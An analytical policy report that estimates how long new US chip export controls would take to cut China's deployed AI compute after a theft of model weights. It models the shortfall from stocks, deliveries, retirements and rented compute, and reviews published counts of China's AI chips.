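# How long new chip controls take to reduce a rival's AI computing power, and how long stolen model weights stay useful

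## What chip controls restrict and what it means for them to take effect

Export controls on AI chips require companies to get a government licence before selling certain chips, or the means of making them, to particular countries or buyers. The United States has applied them to China in roughly their present form since October 2022 to limit the computing power available to Chinese AI developers and the Chinese military.

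The same controls could serve as a penalty for theft. Suppose an American AI company finds that a Chinese group has copied the weights of its newest model. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. The US government can't delete the copy, but it can tighten chip controls so that the group has less computing power to run the stolen model and build the next one.

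New chip controls mostly stop later chips from arriving, so a rival that steals model weights keeps the chips it already has and the penalty is delayed. Meanwhile, newer models overtake the stolen one. The question is when the rival would feel the penalty and whether the stolen model would still be worth anything by then. Almost all the evidence on such delays comes from US controls on China.

### Where a control can cut the supply

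A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, uses chipmaking tools to produce an AI chip's die, the bare piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. A packaging plant joins the die to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The finished chip goes into a server in a data centre, whose owner runs AI models on it or rents it out. A government can block this supply chain at five points.

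The most direct controls restrict finished chips. US rules cover chips based on their performance. Since 2023 they have used both total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and performance density, which is that total divided by the chip's area. A ban on finished chips starts to reduce a rival's computing power when the first blocked chip would have started work. This happens some time after the rule, because chips wait to be installed after delivery.

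Chip controls target high-bandwidth memory (HBM) separately because even a country that can make its own logic dies needs it. In 2025 HBM was also scarcer than the dies. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used about 90% of the world's supply of HBM and of the main advanced packaging process, but only 12% of its advanced logic production. Most of the HBM in the AI chips of Huawei, China's leading designer, was bought or smuggled from abroad, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). How soon a memory ban lowers chip output depends on how much memory the chipmakers have stockpiled.

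The controls cover foundry services, in which a Chinese company designs a chip and pays a foreign factory, such as TSMC in Taiwan, to make it. The United States claims authority over this work through its foreign direct product rule, which covers goods that foreign firms make with American technology, software or equipment. Since January 2025, foundries have had to presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled AI chip. A November 2026 rule left fewer ways to rebut that presumption, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

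Chipmaking tools are the furthest removed from the running model. The best known are the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of them, and each costs over $100 million. A factory can keep producing with the machines it already has, so a ban on new tools limits expansion first. A ban on parts, materials and servicing can affect existing production lines. In *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026), the market research firm TrendForce cites a Reuters report that recent US restrictions on two plants of the chipmaker Hua Hong covered materials as well as tools.

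Rented compute means chips that a foreign or overseas data centre operator owns and a Chinese company uses remotely. The chips never enter China, and *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes renting as the easiest way around limits on physical chips. Rented compute is also the only kind that a control can take away once it is in use. Cloud providers meter their customers for billing and could, in principle, cut them off in real time. But a customer may conceal its identity by renting through an intermediary, or may buy or smuggle chips instead, so the loss of computing power could be smaller than the volume of cancelled rentals.

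As a rough rule, the earlier in the supply chain a control applies, the longer it takes to reduce a country's AI computing power. The country can draw for a while on what it already has at later stages, such as working factories, unfinished wafers, stockpiled memory and uninstalled servers.

### The main US rules, October 2022 to November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. The entries up to September 2025 mostly follow the official timeline in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Later entries, up to mid-2026, draw on a law firm's review, Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

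- **October 2022:** licence requirements for advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and for tools that make advanced chips.
- **October 2023:** tighter chip limits that also catch the A800 and H800, Nvidia's modified versions for China, with revised tool controls in BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).
- **December 2024:** China-wide controls on high-bandwidth memory, and more controls on tools.
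- **January 2025:** the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and for the weights of the most advanced closed models, which BIS never enforced.
- **January 2025:** the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, with its presumption about chips from unapproved designers.
- **April 2025:** a licence requirement for Nvidia's H20, a further modified chip for China.
- **August 2025:** approval of sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308, with 15% of the proceeds going to the US government.
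- **September 2025:** the Affiliates Rule, extending restrictions to firms that blacklisted companies own by half or more; BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it on hold until 10 January 2027.
- **January 2026:** case-by-case licensing for Nvidia's more powerful H200 and similar chips, in BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).
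- **April 2026:** letters halting three US toolmakers' sales to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, as the think tank FDD (2026) reported.
- **November 2026:** a licence requirement for chips bound for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

Two of these entries loosened the controls, which matters for any later penalty because a new control can only remove what the old rules still allowed. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, calculated that the latest policy change would shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January 2026 rule would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s.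 Withdrawing that permission would be an obvious penalty, but its size would depend on how many chips China would otherwise have bought, and Beijing has its own reasons to limit purchases.

### Counting computing power

The usual unit of AI computing power is the H100-equivalent, which expresses a chip's peak arithmetic speed as a multiple of that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. By this measure, one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

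The effect of a penalty should be measured by deployed compute, meaning the installed and running AI chips that a country's developers can use now, whether they own or rent them. Sales figures only approximate this. Epoch AI's database counts chips that are ready for installation, some of which may wait months for a data centre or never reach one. Ownership is also a poor guide, since a developer may rent most of the chips it uses. The gap between chips bought and chips in use could be large in China. AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80% of the country's AI chips may be idle, many of them in badly run facilities belonging to state firms. That figure is uncertain, but if even half that share is idle, China could soften the effect of a cut in deliveries for some time by putting those chips to use.

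Effective compute is deployed compute adjusted for how well the chips, memory, networking and software turn nominal speed into useful work. A control can reduce effective compute without changing the number of H100-equivalents, for instance by pushing developers from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Tang and Tran rate Huawei's chips as generally behind the H200 in software and in networking across large clusters. Better software can recover some of the loss.

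The stock is the chips already in use, and the inflow is the chips added in a period. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that pace, the past year's sales would make up 60% of all the computing power ever sold (1 − 1/2.5), and the past two years' sales 84%. China's inflow may grow at a different rate from the world's, but when global sales grow this fast, a country whose deliveries stop can fall behind quickly even if it keeps every chip it has.

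### Why training and running a model need different things

To train a model, a cluster of chips passes huge batches of text through it and then adjusts the weights. Each time a chip fetches a weight from memory, it uses that weight in thousands of multiplications, one for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its share of the batch. The chip spends most of its time calculating, so training speed depends mainly on how fast it does arithmetic.

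Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, is different because the model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to read the weights from memory again for each token. A single H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes per second and do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If the model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, reading them once takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token, a multiplication and an addition per weight, takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the chip spends nearly all its time reading from memory.

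Operators narrow the gap by serving many users with each reading of the weights. But each conversation also has its own stored context, which the chip must read separately and which grows with the length of the task. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* therefore predicts that shortages will be worst in the long-context work that AI agents do. The split between training and inference isn't perfectly clean. The ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth varies substantially with the use and the model's design, according to *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026). Reinforcement learning also includes a lot of inference, because the model has to write answers before it can learn from them.

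Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the October 2023 limits, which restricted computing power but not memory. The H20 has about a sixth of the H200's computing power, but it reads memory at about 4 terabytes per second, faster than an H100. This makes it weak for training but good for inference, so counting it in H100-equivalents badly understates its value to someone who already has a trained model. A ban on high-bandwidth memory, by contrast, hurts inference most.

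The two capacities can also grow at different speeds. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. A country stuck with older chips could therefore fall behind faster in running models than in H100-equivalents. The capacity to run models matters first to someone who steals weights, because the victim has already done the training.

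Some evidence suggests that past controls worked this way. According to AI Frontiers, these controls did little to stop Chinese labs from training competitive models but may have made it harder to serve those models to many users. Its main example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which restricted access to its service after releasing its R1 model in early 2025, presumably because it lacked chips. This evidence is weak because the shortage is inferred from DeepSeek's behaviour and is hard to reconcile with the reports of idle data centres.

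### Three meanings of "taking effect"

Suppose a country has 100 units of deployed compute and would have added another 100 at an even pace over the next year. A new control immediately halves the country's chip deliveries. Ignoring chip failures and installation delays, it has 112.5 units after three months instead of 125, and 150 after a year instead of 200. The control affects deliveries at once, but its effect on deployed compute builds over the year.

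The effect of a new control is measured by the shortfall, the percentage by which a country's deployed compute is below what it would have been without that control. If C(t) is the compute the country has deployed at time t, and B(t) is what it would have deployed without the new control, the shortfall is 1 − C(t)/B(t). In the example, it is 10% after three months and 25% after a year.

In one sense, chip controls take effect when they cause the first measurable shortfall. This happens early, but the date depends on who is measuring. The thief's own engineers know as soon as an order fails to arrive. An outside analyst relies on estimates like Epoch AI's, where the high end of most ranges is about twice the low end, and could easily miss a 10% shortfall.

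Taking effect can also mean that the rival's computing power is a stated percentage below what it would have been without the control, and the date depends heavily on the percentage chosen. In the example, the shortfall reaches 10% after three months and 25% after a year. It approaches 50% but never reaches it, because the control halves deliveries.

In the strictest sense, a control takes effect when it causes an absolute fall, leaving the country with less compute than it had on the day of the control. This does not happen in the example, where compute grows by half in a year. Even a complete ban on deliveries would only hold the country at 100 units, a shortfall of 50% after a year, until old chips began to fail. Before then, compute would fall only if somebody switched off compute already in use, which in practice means rented compute.

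Many disputes about how fast controls work arise because people use different meanings of "work". People who point out that China's computing power and models kept improving after 2022 are saying that there was no absolute fall, which is compatible with a large shortfall. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and never money, which is evidence of a shortfall at a firm whose models kept improving. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats DeepSeek's success as partly a failure of earlier controls but still defends the policy. Official aims don't settle which meaning to use. Tang and Tran complain that the U.S. government has never decided whether it wants to cap China's capability, slow its growth or merely shape the conditions of that growth.

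Nobody can observe B(t), so every estimate of the shortfall relies on a guess about what the country would have bought, built or rented without the controls. The shortfall is still the better measure for a penalty, because most of the harm a chip control can do to a thief is lost growth in computing power. The delay has a definite length only once somebody specifies how large a shortfall would hurt.

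## A calculation of the delay from stocks, deliveries and retirements

The simple calculation below estimates when new chip controls would cause a chosen shortfall in a rival's AI computing power. It is original to this report, not a published forecast, and most of its inputs are round numbers used to make the steps easy to follow.

The calculation follows the perpetual inventory method, which economists use to estimate a country's stock of machinery. They take last year's stock, subtract the share that wore out and add what firms bought this year. Stevens (1989), in *A Substitute for the Capital Stock Variable in Investment Functions*, writes this as K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ)K(t − 1), where K is the stock, I is investment and δ is the share lost each year. The same method works for AI chips. Epoch AI estimates the total computing power of Nvidia's chips in roughly this way, starting from sales,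 allowing three months for installation and removing chips as they reach the end of their expected lives.

### Deriving the shortfall

The model needs four numbers:

- g is the rate at which the country's deployed compute would have grown without the new control. A stock that doubles every year has g = 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.
- d is the retirement rate, the share of the stock that fails or that owners switch off each year.
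- b is the share of the inflow that the control blocks. It refers to computing power, so if buyers get the same number of chips at a quarter of the speed, b is 75%.
- L is the installation delay, in years.

If a country has 100 units of compute running, a growth rate g = 0.69 and a retirement rate d = 0.1, it needs deliveries at a rate of 79 units a year to stay on its path, 69 to grow and 10 to replace retired chips. Without the control, its rate of deliveries would be (g + d) × B(t), where B(t) is the compute it would have had at time t. *Aggregate Capital Stock Estimations* (2017) uses this relation in reverse, dividing a country's investment by the sum of its growth and depreciation rates to estimate its initial capital stock.

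After the installation delay, only a share 1 − b of those deliveries reaches the stock. Blocked deliveries then widen the gap between B(t) and the actual stock C(t) by b(g + d)B(t) a year. Retirements narrow it by d times the gap a year, because fewer chips retire from C(t) than from B(t).

The shortfall, s, is this gap divided by B(t). Because B(t) grows at rate g, a gap of fixed size becomes a smaller percentage over time. Together these effects give the yearly change in the shortfall:

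ds/dt = b(g + d) − (d × s) − (g × s) = (g + d)(b − s)

The shortfall therefore climbs towards b and slows down as it gets closer. It is zero until time L, and after that:

**shortfall = b × (1 − e^(−(g + d)(t − L)))**

The formula matches the earlier example of a country whose deliveries halve, which assumed no retirements and no delay. With b = 0.5 and g = 0.69, it gives the same 25% after a year.

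The speed of the penalty depends on g + d, the country's yearly deliveries divided by its stock, so a cut in deliveries hurts a country sooner if it is building faster.

### A worked example

Suppose that a rival's stock of chips is 100 on the day the control takes effect, and that it would have doubled every year without the control. Suppose also that 10% of chips are retired each year, the control blocks 60% of deliveries, and chips take half a year to go from delivery to operation.

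| Months after the control | Compute without the control | Compute with the control | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 141 | 141 | 0% |
| 12 | 200 | 161 | 20% |
| 18 | 283 | 190 | 33% |
| 24 | 400 | 233 | 42% |
| 36 | 800 | 386 | 52% |

The controls don't reduce the rival's computing power for the first six months, because the chips that start work in that period had already arrived. The shortfall in computing power then grows by about four percentage points a month at first, and more slowly later. It reaches 10% just before month 9, 25% in month 15 and 50% around month 33.

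The loss can also be measured as a delay. At month 12, the country has the compute it would have had about four months earlier without the control. At month 36, it is a little over a year behind. Because the shortfall can't exceed 60%, the delay never exceeds about 16 months, however long the control lasts.

### Which inputs matter most

The retirement rate, d, has little effect on the shortfall because retirements are small compared with the growth of a stock that doubles every year. Raising d from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the 12-month shortfall from about 20% to 23%, and the 24-month shortfall from 42% to 46%.

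Epoch AI found something similar in its Nvidia estimate. When it changed the assumed average chip life from five years to three or nine, the stock still grew 2.3-fold a year and the total changed only moderately.

When a stock of chips grows quickly, most of its chips are new, so few retire each year. If the stock grows 2.3-fold a year and chip lifetimes cluster around five years, as Epoch AI assumes, only about 3% of the chips retire each year, compared with the 20% that a five-year life might suggest. The retirement rate would rise after a ban, as the stock aged.

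However, a high retirement rate makes a penalty much stronger only if the chips are really breaking. Owners often switch chips off because newer ones are cheaper to run, and a country that can't get newer ones would presumably keep the old ones going. If the country stopped retiring chips once the control began to reduce deliveries, the 12-month shortfall would fall from 20% to 16% if d was 0.1, and from 23% to about 12.5% if d was 0.3.

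The installation delay, L, matters more, at least in the first year. The 12-month shortfall is 27% if L is three months, 11% if it is nine months, and zero if it is a year. Epoch AI assumed three months between sale and first operation, based on what it calls loose priors, and tested one to six months. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that chipmakers may record a sale when they deliver to a server assembler, which adds to the wait. Half a year is therefore a cautious choice for finished chips. For a ban on memory or dies, L must also include the time needed to turn the part into a working chip.

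Plausible growth rates range widely. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At the other end, Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports a projection by the market research firm IDC that China's capacity will rise from 1,037 to 2,782 exaflops (billion billion operations per second) between the end of 2025 and 2028. If the second figure is for the end of 2028, that is only 1.4-fold a year. With the other inputs unchanged, the shortfalls are:

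| Yearly growth without the control | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 12% | 28% | 39% |
| 2-fold | 20% | 42% | 52% |
| 2.3-fold | 22% | 45% | 54% |
| 3-fold | 27% | 50% | 57% |

The estimated shortfall also depends on the unit used. If China's capacity to run AI agents would have grown 4.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for the world, the 12-month shortfall in that capacity would be 33%. That estimate is probably too high, because much of the world's gain came from new chips that existing rules already keep out of China.

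The shortfall is proportional to the blocked share, and a 60% share assumes a strong control. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts legal imports at only about a quarter of the AI computing power on Chinese soil; the rest is smuggled or made in China. If deliveries have the same mix, ending legal imports of finished chips would give b = 25%, with a shortfall of 8% after 12 months and 17% after 24. Reaching 60% would also require action against smuggling or China's own chip production.

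If installation takes six months and the stock would otherwise double every year, stopping every delivery produces a shortfall of 33% after 12 months and 70% after 24. These are the largest shortfalls that any control on deliveries could produce under those assumptions.

### When the stock itself would shrink

The stock falls in absolute terms only if retirements exceed the deliveries that still get through. When the control first bites, the country still receives (1 − b)(g + d) of its stock a year and loses d. The stock therefore shrinks at first only if

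b > g / (g + d)

The threshold is about 87% in the worked example. Raising d to 0.3 lowers it to about 70%. Slower growth also lowers it, so with 1.4-fold growth and d = 0.1, blocking 77% would be enough.

The decline is temporary because the model assumes the control blocks a fixed share of deliveries that would otherwise have kept growing. The deliveries that get through therefore also grow, and eventually exceed retirements. If the control blocks 90% of deliveries and d = 0.1, the stock shrinks for about four months, losing less than half a percent, and then grows again. With d = 0.3, it shrinks for about 16 months and loses around 14%.

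The stock shrinks indefinitely only under a complete block, by roughly 10% in the first year with d = 0.1 or 26% with d = 0.3. This is the only case where the retirement rate, d, matters a lot. A good estimate of it is needed to predict whether a ban would leave a rival with fewer working chips, but is much less important for predicting how far the rival would fall behind.

### Stockpiles and advance buying

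A stockpile of uninstalled chips lengthens L by the number of months it can replace blocked deliveries. If it covers six months, L in the worked example rises from six months to twelve. The shortfall then reaches each level six months later: it is still zero at month 12, 33% at month 24 and 48% at month 36.

A stockpile lasts longer under a partial ban than under a full one because it only has to replace the blocked deliveries. If the control blocks 60% of deliveries, a reserve equal to three months of total deliveries, or about a fifth of the running stock, would last five months at a constant rate of delivery. Since deliveries would have been growing, it lasts about four and a half months.

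Stockpiled parts also delay the effect of a ban, as long as the chipmaker has the other parts it needs. A year's supply of HBM delays the effect of a memory ban by about a year, but not that of a ban on dies.

The stockpile should include the reportedly idle chips in Chinese data centres, to the extent that their owners can use them. It should exclude chips awaiting routine installation, because L already accounts for them.

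The model also assumes that the country uses up its stockpile before it accepts any shortfall. A cautious government might ration the stockpile instead, and the shortfall would then start earlier and grow more slowly.

Buyers can stockpile chips once a government announces or hints at a control. If they have three months' warning and double their deliveries in that time, they gain an extra three months' worth of deliveries. If the control then blocks 60% of deliveries, this stockpile delays its effect by the same four and a half months as above, on top of the three months of warning. Threatening a penalty can therefore delay its effect by more than the notice period, provided that sellers have enough chips to meet the extra demand.

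### Cutting off rented compute

Rented compute needs a separate term because a cut-off acts at once. Let r be its share of the country's deployed compute. If the cut-off is complete and the rented part would have grown as fast as the rest, the total shortfall is

r + (1 − r) × b × (1 − e^(−(g + d)(t − L)))

If r is 30% and the control on owned chips is the one in the worked example, the shortfall is 30% from the first day and stays at that level for six months. It then grows to 44% at month 12, 59% at month 24 and 66% at month 36. Through deliveries alone, a shortfall of even 25% takes more than 14 months.

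The country's stock also falls in absolute terms, from 100 units to 70. Owned chips that arrived before the control are still going into service, so the stock returns to 100 after about six and a half months. Without the control, it would have reached about 146 by then.

A 30% rented share is reasonable for China. ChinaTalk estimates that the country rents a little over a third of its AI compute, though this is the least certain part of its count. A complete cut-off of rented compute is much less realistic. If customers recovered half of the lost capacity through intermediaries, the shortfall would start at 15% and reach 29% at month 12, which is still larger than the 20% shortfall from blocking deliveries alone.

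### How the GATE model treats compute

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the world economy, also treats computing power as a stock that wears out. Each year, the stock changes by investment in new chips multiplied by the computing power that a dollar buys, minus depreciation. The higher value of d above is *GATE*'s depreciation rate of 0.3 a year.

*GATE* has no installation delay, so new investment adds to the stock of computing power at once. Cost is what limits rapid growth, because each additional unit costs more the faster the world tries to expand its computing power. The model moves in one-year steps, so it couldn't show what happens in the first six months of a penalty. It also treats the world as a whole, so it doesn't represent a country that others cut off.

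*GATE*'s reasoning about costs is still useful for judging b. The paper sets the default timescale for expanding compute at two years because building a chip factory usually takes 1.6 to 2.2 years. If a blocked country needs new factories to replace its imports, assuming a constant b is reasonable for the first two years but doubtful after that. The 36-month figures above are therefore more likely than the 12-month ones to be too high.

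*GATE* also separates hardware progress from software progress. Better hardware improves only the chips a country buys later, while better software raises the output of every chip it already has. A country under a ban therefore still benefits from software progress after it loses access to better hardware.

*GATE* cites studies that found that the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard halves every 9 to 16 months. At that pace, if a country received no new chips and lost existing ones at *GATE*'s annual loss rate of 0.3, its effective compute would still grow by 25% to 87% a year. An absolute fall in effective compute is therefore very unlikely, even under a complete ban.

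Software improvements don't reduce the shortfall if they come at the same pace with and without the control, because they multiply C(t) and B(t) by the same factor, which cancels out. The shortfall changes only if the control itself speeds up or slows down the country's software work.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that export controls on AI hardware are unlikely to slow a rival's algorithmic progress, so the control probably wouldn't add to the shortfall in this way. Chip scarcity could even push engineers to find savings they would otherwise have ignored, making the shortfall in effective compute smaller than the formula predicts.

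### What the formula leaves out

The formula takes b as given, but a country can reduce it by finding other chips. If domestic producers and smugglers together replace a third of what the control blocks, b drops from 60% to 40%. The shortfall is then 13% at month 12 and 28% at month 24.

Domestic production can grow quickly. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Huawei's output rose from about 180,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 530,000 in 2025. Only growth beyond what would have happened anyway counts as replacement, because B(t) already includes the rest. According to the same source, Huawei also relied on imported dies and memory until the US tightened the relevant controls. A new control might therefore limit this source of replacement too.

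The same caution applies to smuggling, because B(t) already includes existing smuggling and what matters is how much it would expand after a new ban. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of the country's total. A trade this large suggests that smugglers have the contacts to try to expand it, but the figures can't show how many more chips they could get.

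For a theft, the formula's most important omission is reallocation, because it describes a whole country's compute, while the thief may be one company or a government project. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* lists centralising compute among the ways China might respond to its gap with the United States. Suppose the group with the stolen weights would have used 5% of the country's compute without the controls. In the worked example, the government could give the group as much compute as it would have had by raising its share to 6.2% at month 12 and 10.4% at month 36, leaving other Chinese users to bear the whole loss.

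## Counts of China's existing AI chips and studies of how long such chips last

How much a thief can still do after a penalty depends on how many chips it already has and how long they last. Neither number is public for China, so outside analysts have to estimate the stock, and most of the evidence on AI chip lifespans comes from American data centres.

The most detailed public counts of China's AI chips come from two 2026 articles in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Aqib Zakaria adds up the chips China could have obtained from each source. Nick Corvino estimates the number from the amount of AI work Chinese companies do. They compared results only after finishing, and both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of a world total of roughly 20 million.

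### Counting chips by source

Zakaria's count has four parts:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

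Legally imported chips are the easiest to count, because the sellers are public companies and made most of these chips specifically for China. The main uncertainty is how many A100s China imported, because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide until the October 2022 controls. Zakaria guessed about 198,000.

For 2024, Zakaria used an estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips from CNAS, a Washington think tank, and counted each chip as one H100. CNAS (2025) drew on press reports of individual deals, such as a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. For 2025, Zakaria ran a simulation that drew random values for each uncertain input 200,000 times, and got a median of 312,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. The median had been 240,000 before news broke of an alleged plot by Supermicro executives to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, so this one criminal case raised the estimate by 30%.

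Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is higher, at 660,000, and combines evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains with evidence of chips on sale inside China. Its estimated chip count is only about 23% above the CNAS and ChinaTalk figures. The rest of the difference comes from assuming that more of the chips were fast recent models. Using Epoch AI's figure would raise China's total to about 3.1 million.

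Huawei made more than three quarters of the domestic computing power, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the faster 910Cs. Nine other companies, led by Alibaba's chip unit, made the rest. Chinese chips may not reach their advertised speeds, so the estimate of domestic computing power could be too high even if the number of chips is right.

Rented chips are the most uncertain part of the count. Zakaria started with known clusters, such as one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and applied a multiplier to account for unreported ones. No major American cloud provider would tell him what share of its capacity serves Chinese companies.

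The range for the total runs almost exactly from the sum of the four low ends (1.75 million) to the sum of the four high ends (4.8 million). A range that wide makes sense only if all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the range narrows to very roughly 2.2 to 4 million.

The count doesn't subtract chips that have burned out. It also excludes chips from the smallest Chinese chipmakers and orders for Nvidia's H200 that were still awaiting approval.

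### Working backwards from demand

Corvino's estimate has four steps:

1. Chinese AI services need the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running around the clock. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, because demand falls at night and operators keep some spare capacity. The services therefore need about 431,000.
2. Training takes about 298 million H100-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, each chip supplies 2,336 hours, so training needs about 128,000 chips.
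3. Together, these give a minimum of about 558,000 H100-equivalents.
4. Many other chips are in transit, in reserve or between training runs. Corvino assumes that only 20% of the whole fleet is working at any moment, and 558,000 divided by 20% is 2.8 million.

Several of the inputs are guesses. The largest inference category is business use, at about 50,000 H100-equivalents. Corvino based that figure on OpenAI's disclosures about its biggest customers and a guess that Chinese businesses use 40% as much AI as American ones. He thinks anything from 20,000 to 70,000 is possible. He is least confident in his figure of 45,000 for surveillance, military and industrial uses. Some 300 million casual chatbot users need only about 1,000.

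For training, he started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. He raised this by half because he suspects that Chinese labs understate their computing power, then estimated how many such runs they do in a year.

### Why the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks

Corvino's total depends largely on the last step, which assumes a share of the fleet is working at any moment. The total is 5.6 million if that share is 10% and 1.9 million if it is 30%. Any supply count between those figures would have fitted his range, so the close match between the two central estimates is partly luck.

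Corvino took the 20% figure from conversations and the range others commonly propose. It also matches media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips are idle. If those reports exaggerate, his total is too high. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) track more than 1,000 Chinese data centre sites in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* and call it lazy to assume that China's data centres are empty.

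The two totals also measure slightly different things. Corvino's 20% applies to every chip that China has ever bought, but more than a third of Zakaria's total is rented, and companies have less reason to rent chips they don't use. Without the rented chips, Zakaria's count is 1.8 million. Corvino's minimum of 558,000 is 31% of that, just above the top of the range he considers plausible. However, some of the work presumably runs on rented chips.

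The agreement still helps rule out extreme totals. A total far below one million would leave too few chips for the work that Chinese companies can be seen doing, and a total far above five million would mean that almost all the chips were idle. But the agreement doesn't justify treating 2.8 million as accurate to within, say, 20%, and Zakaria and Corvino are confident only of the order of magnitude.

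### Newer counts and official figures

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, or about one million H100-equivalents, at the end of 2025. This excludes rented chips, smuggled chips and Chinese chips from makers other than Huawei. The matching parts of Zakaria's count total 1.16 million, but he took most of those figures from Epoch AI, so the similar total isn't independent confirmation.

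Epoch AI's later project, *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records instead of company sales. It estimates that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in China, including Chinese-made chips. Ten percent of a world total of 20 million would be two million, close to Zakaria's figure of 1.8 million chips located in China, though the 10% share may refer to a later and larger world total.

The customs data also offer a check on smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In the Supermicro case, $2.5 billion of servers held about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same prices, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That is a large amount for one route, although it may overlap with cases that the smuggling estimates already include.

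King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The low end counts only rentals that journalists and companies have reported. The high end is all the capacity that King thinks is commercially available to rent, after subtracting what the leading American labs use. She thinks the true figure is probably near the low end. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post story, puts it at about one million for 2026.

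All these stock figures are becoming outdated. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investment firm's blog post, cites IDC figures of about two million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, including 572,000 from Huawei. Huawei's chips alone would add 190,000 to 440,000 H100-equivalents, depending on whether they perform like the 910B or the 910C.

IDC's two million shipped chips can't be added to the 2.8 million, because IDC counts individual chips, many of them much slower than an H100. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, which has the same problem because it is also a count of individual chips. Zakaria's 904,000 H100-equivalents of domestic computing power represent about 2.4 million chips, so the average Chinese chip has a little over a third of the computing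 power of an H100.

Tao reports that China's official total for computing power was 788 exaflops in June 2025, measured with 16-bit numbers. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so roughly 1,000 H100s provide one exaflop, and the official total equals about 790,000 H100s.

A reader's comment under the supply article on ChinaTalk cites a Chinese government speech that gave a total of 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025. If that figure also refers to 16-bit operations, it is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, fairly close to Zakaria's 1.8 million for chips in China. But the official total would then have doubled in six months and be about 50% above IDC's projection for the same date. It seems at least as likely that officials changed what they count as that the total grew that fast.

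China also set an official target of 300 exaflops for 2025, which *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports in 32-bit operations. An H100 does roughly 15 times as many 16-bit operations per second as ordinary 32-bit ones, so this target isn't comparable with the 788 exaflops.

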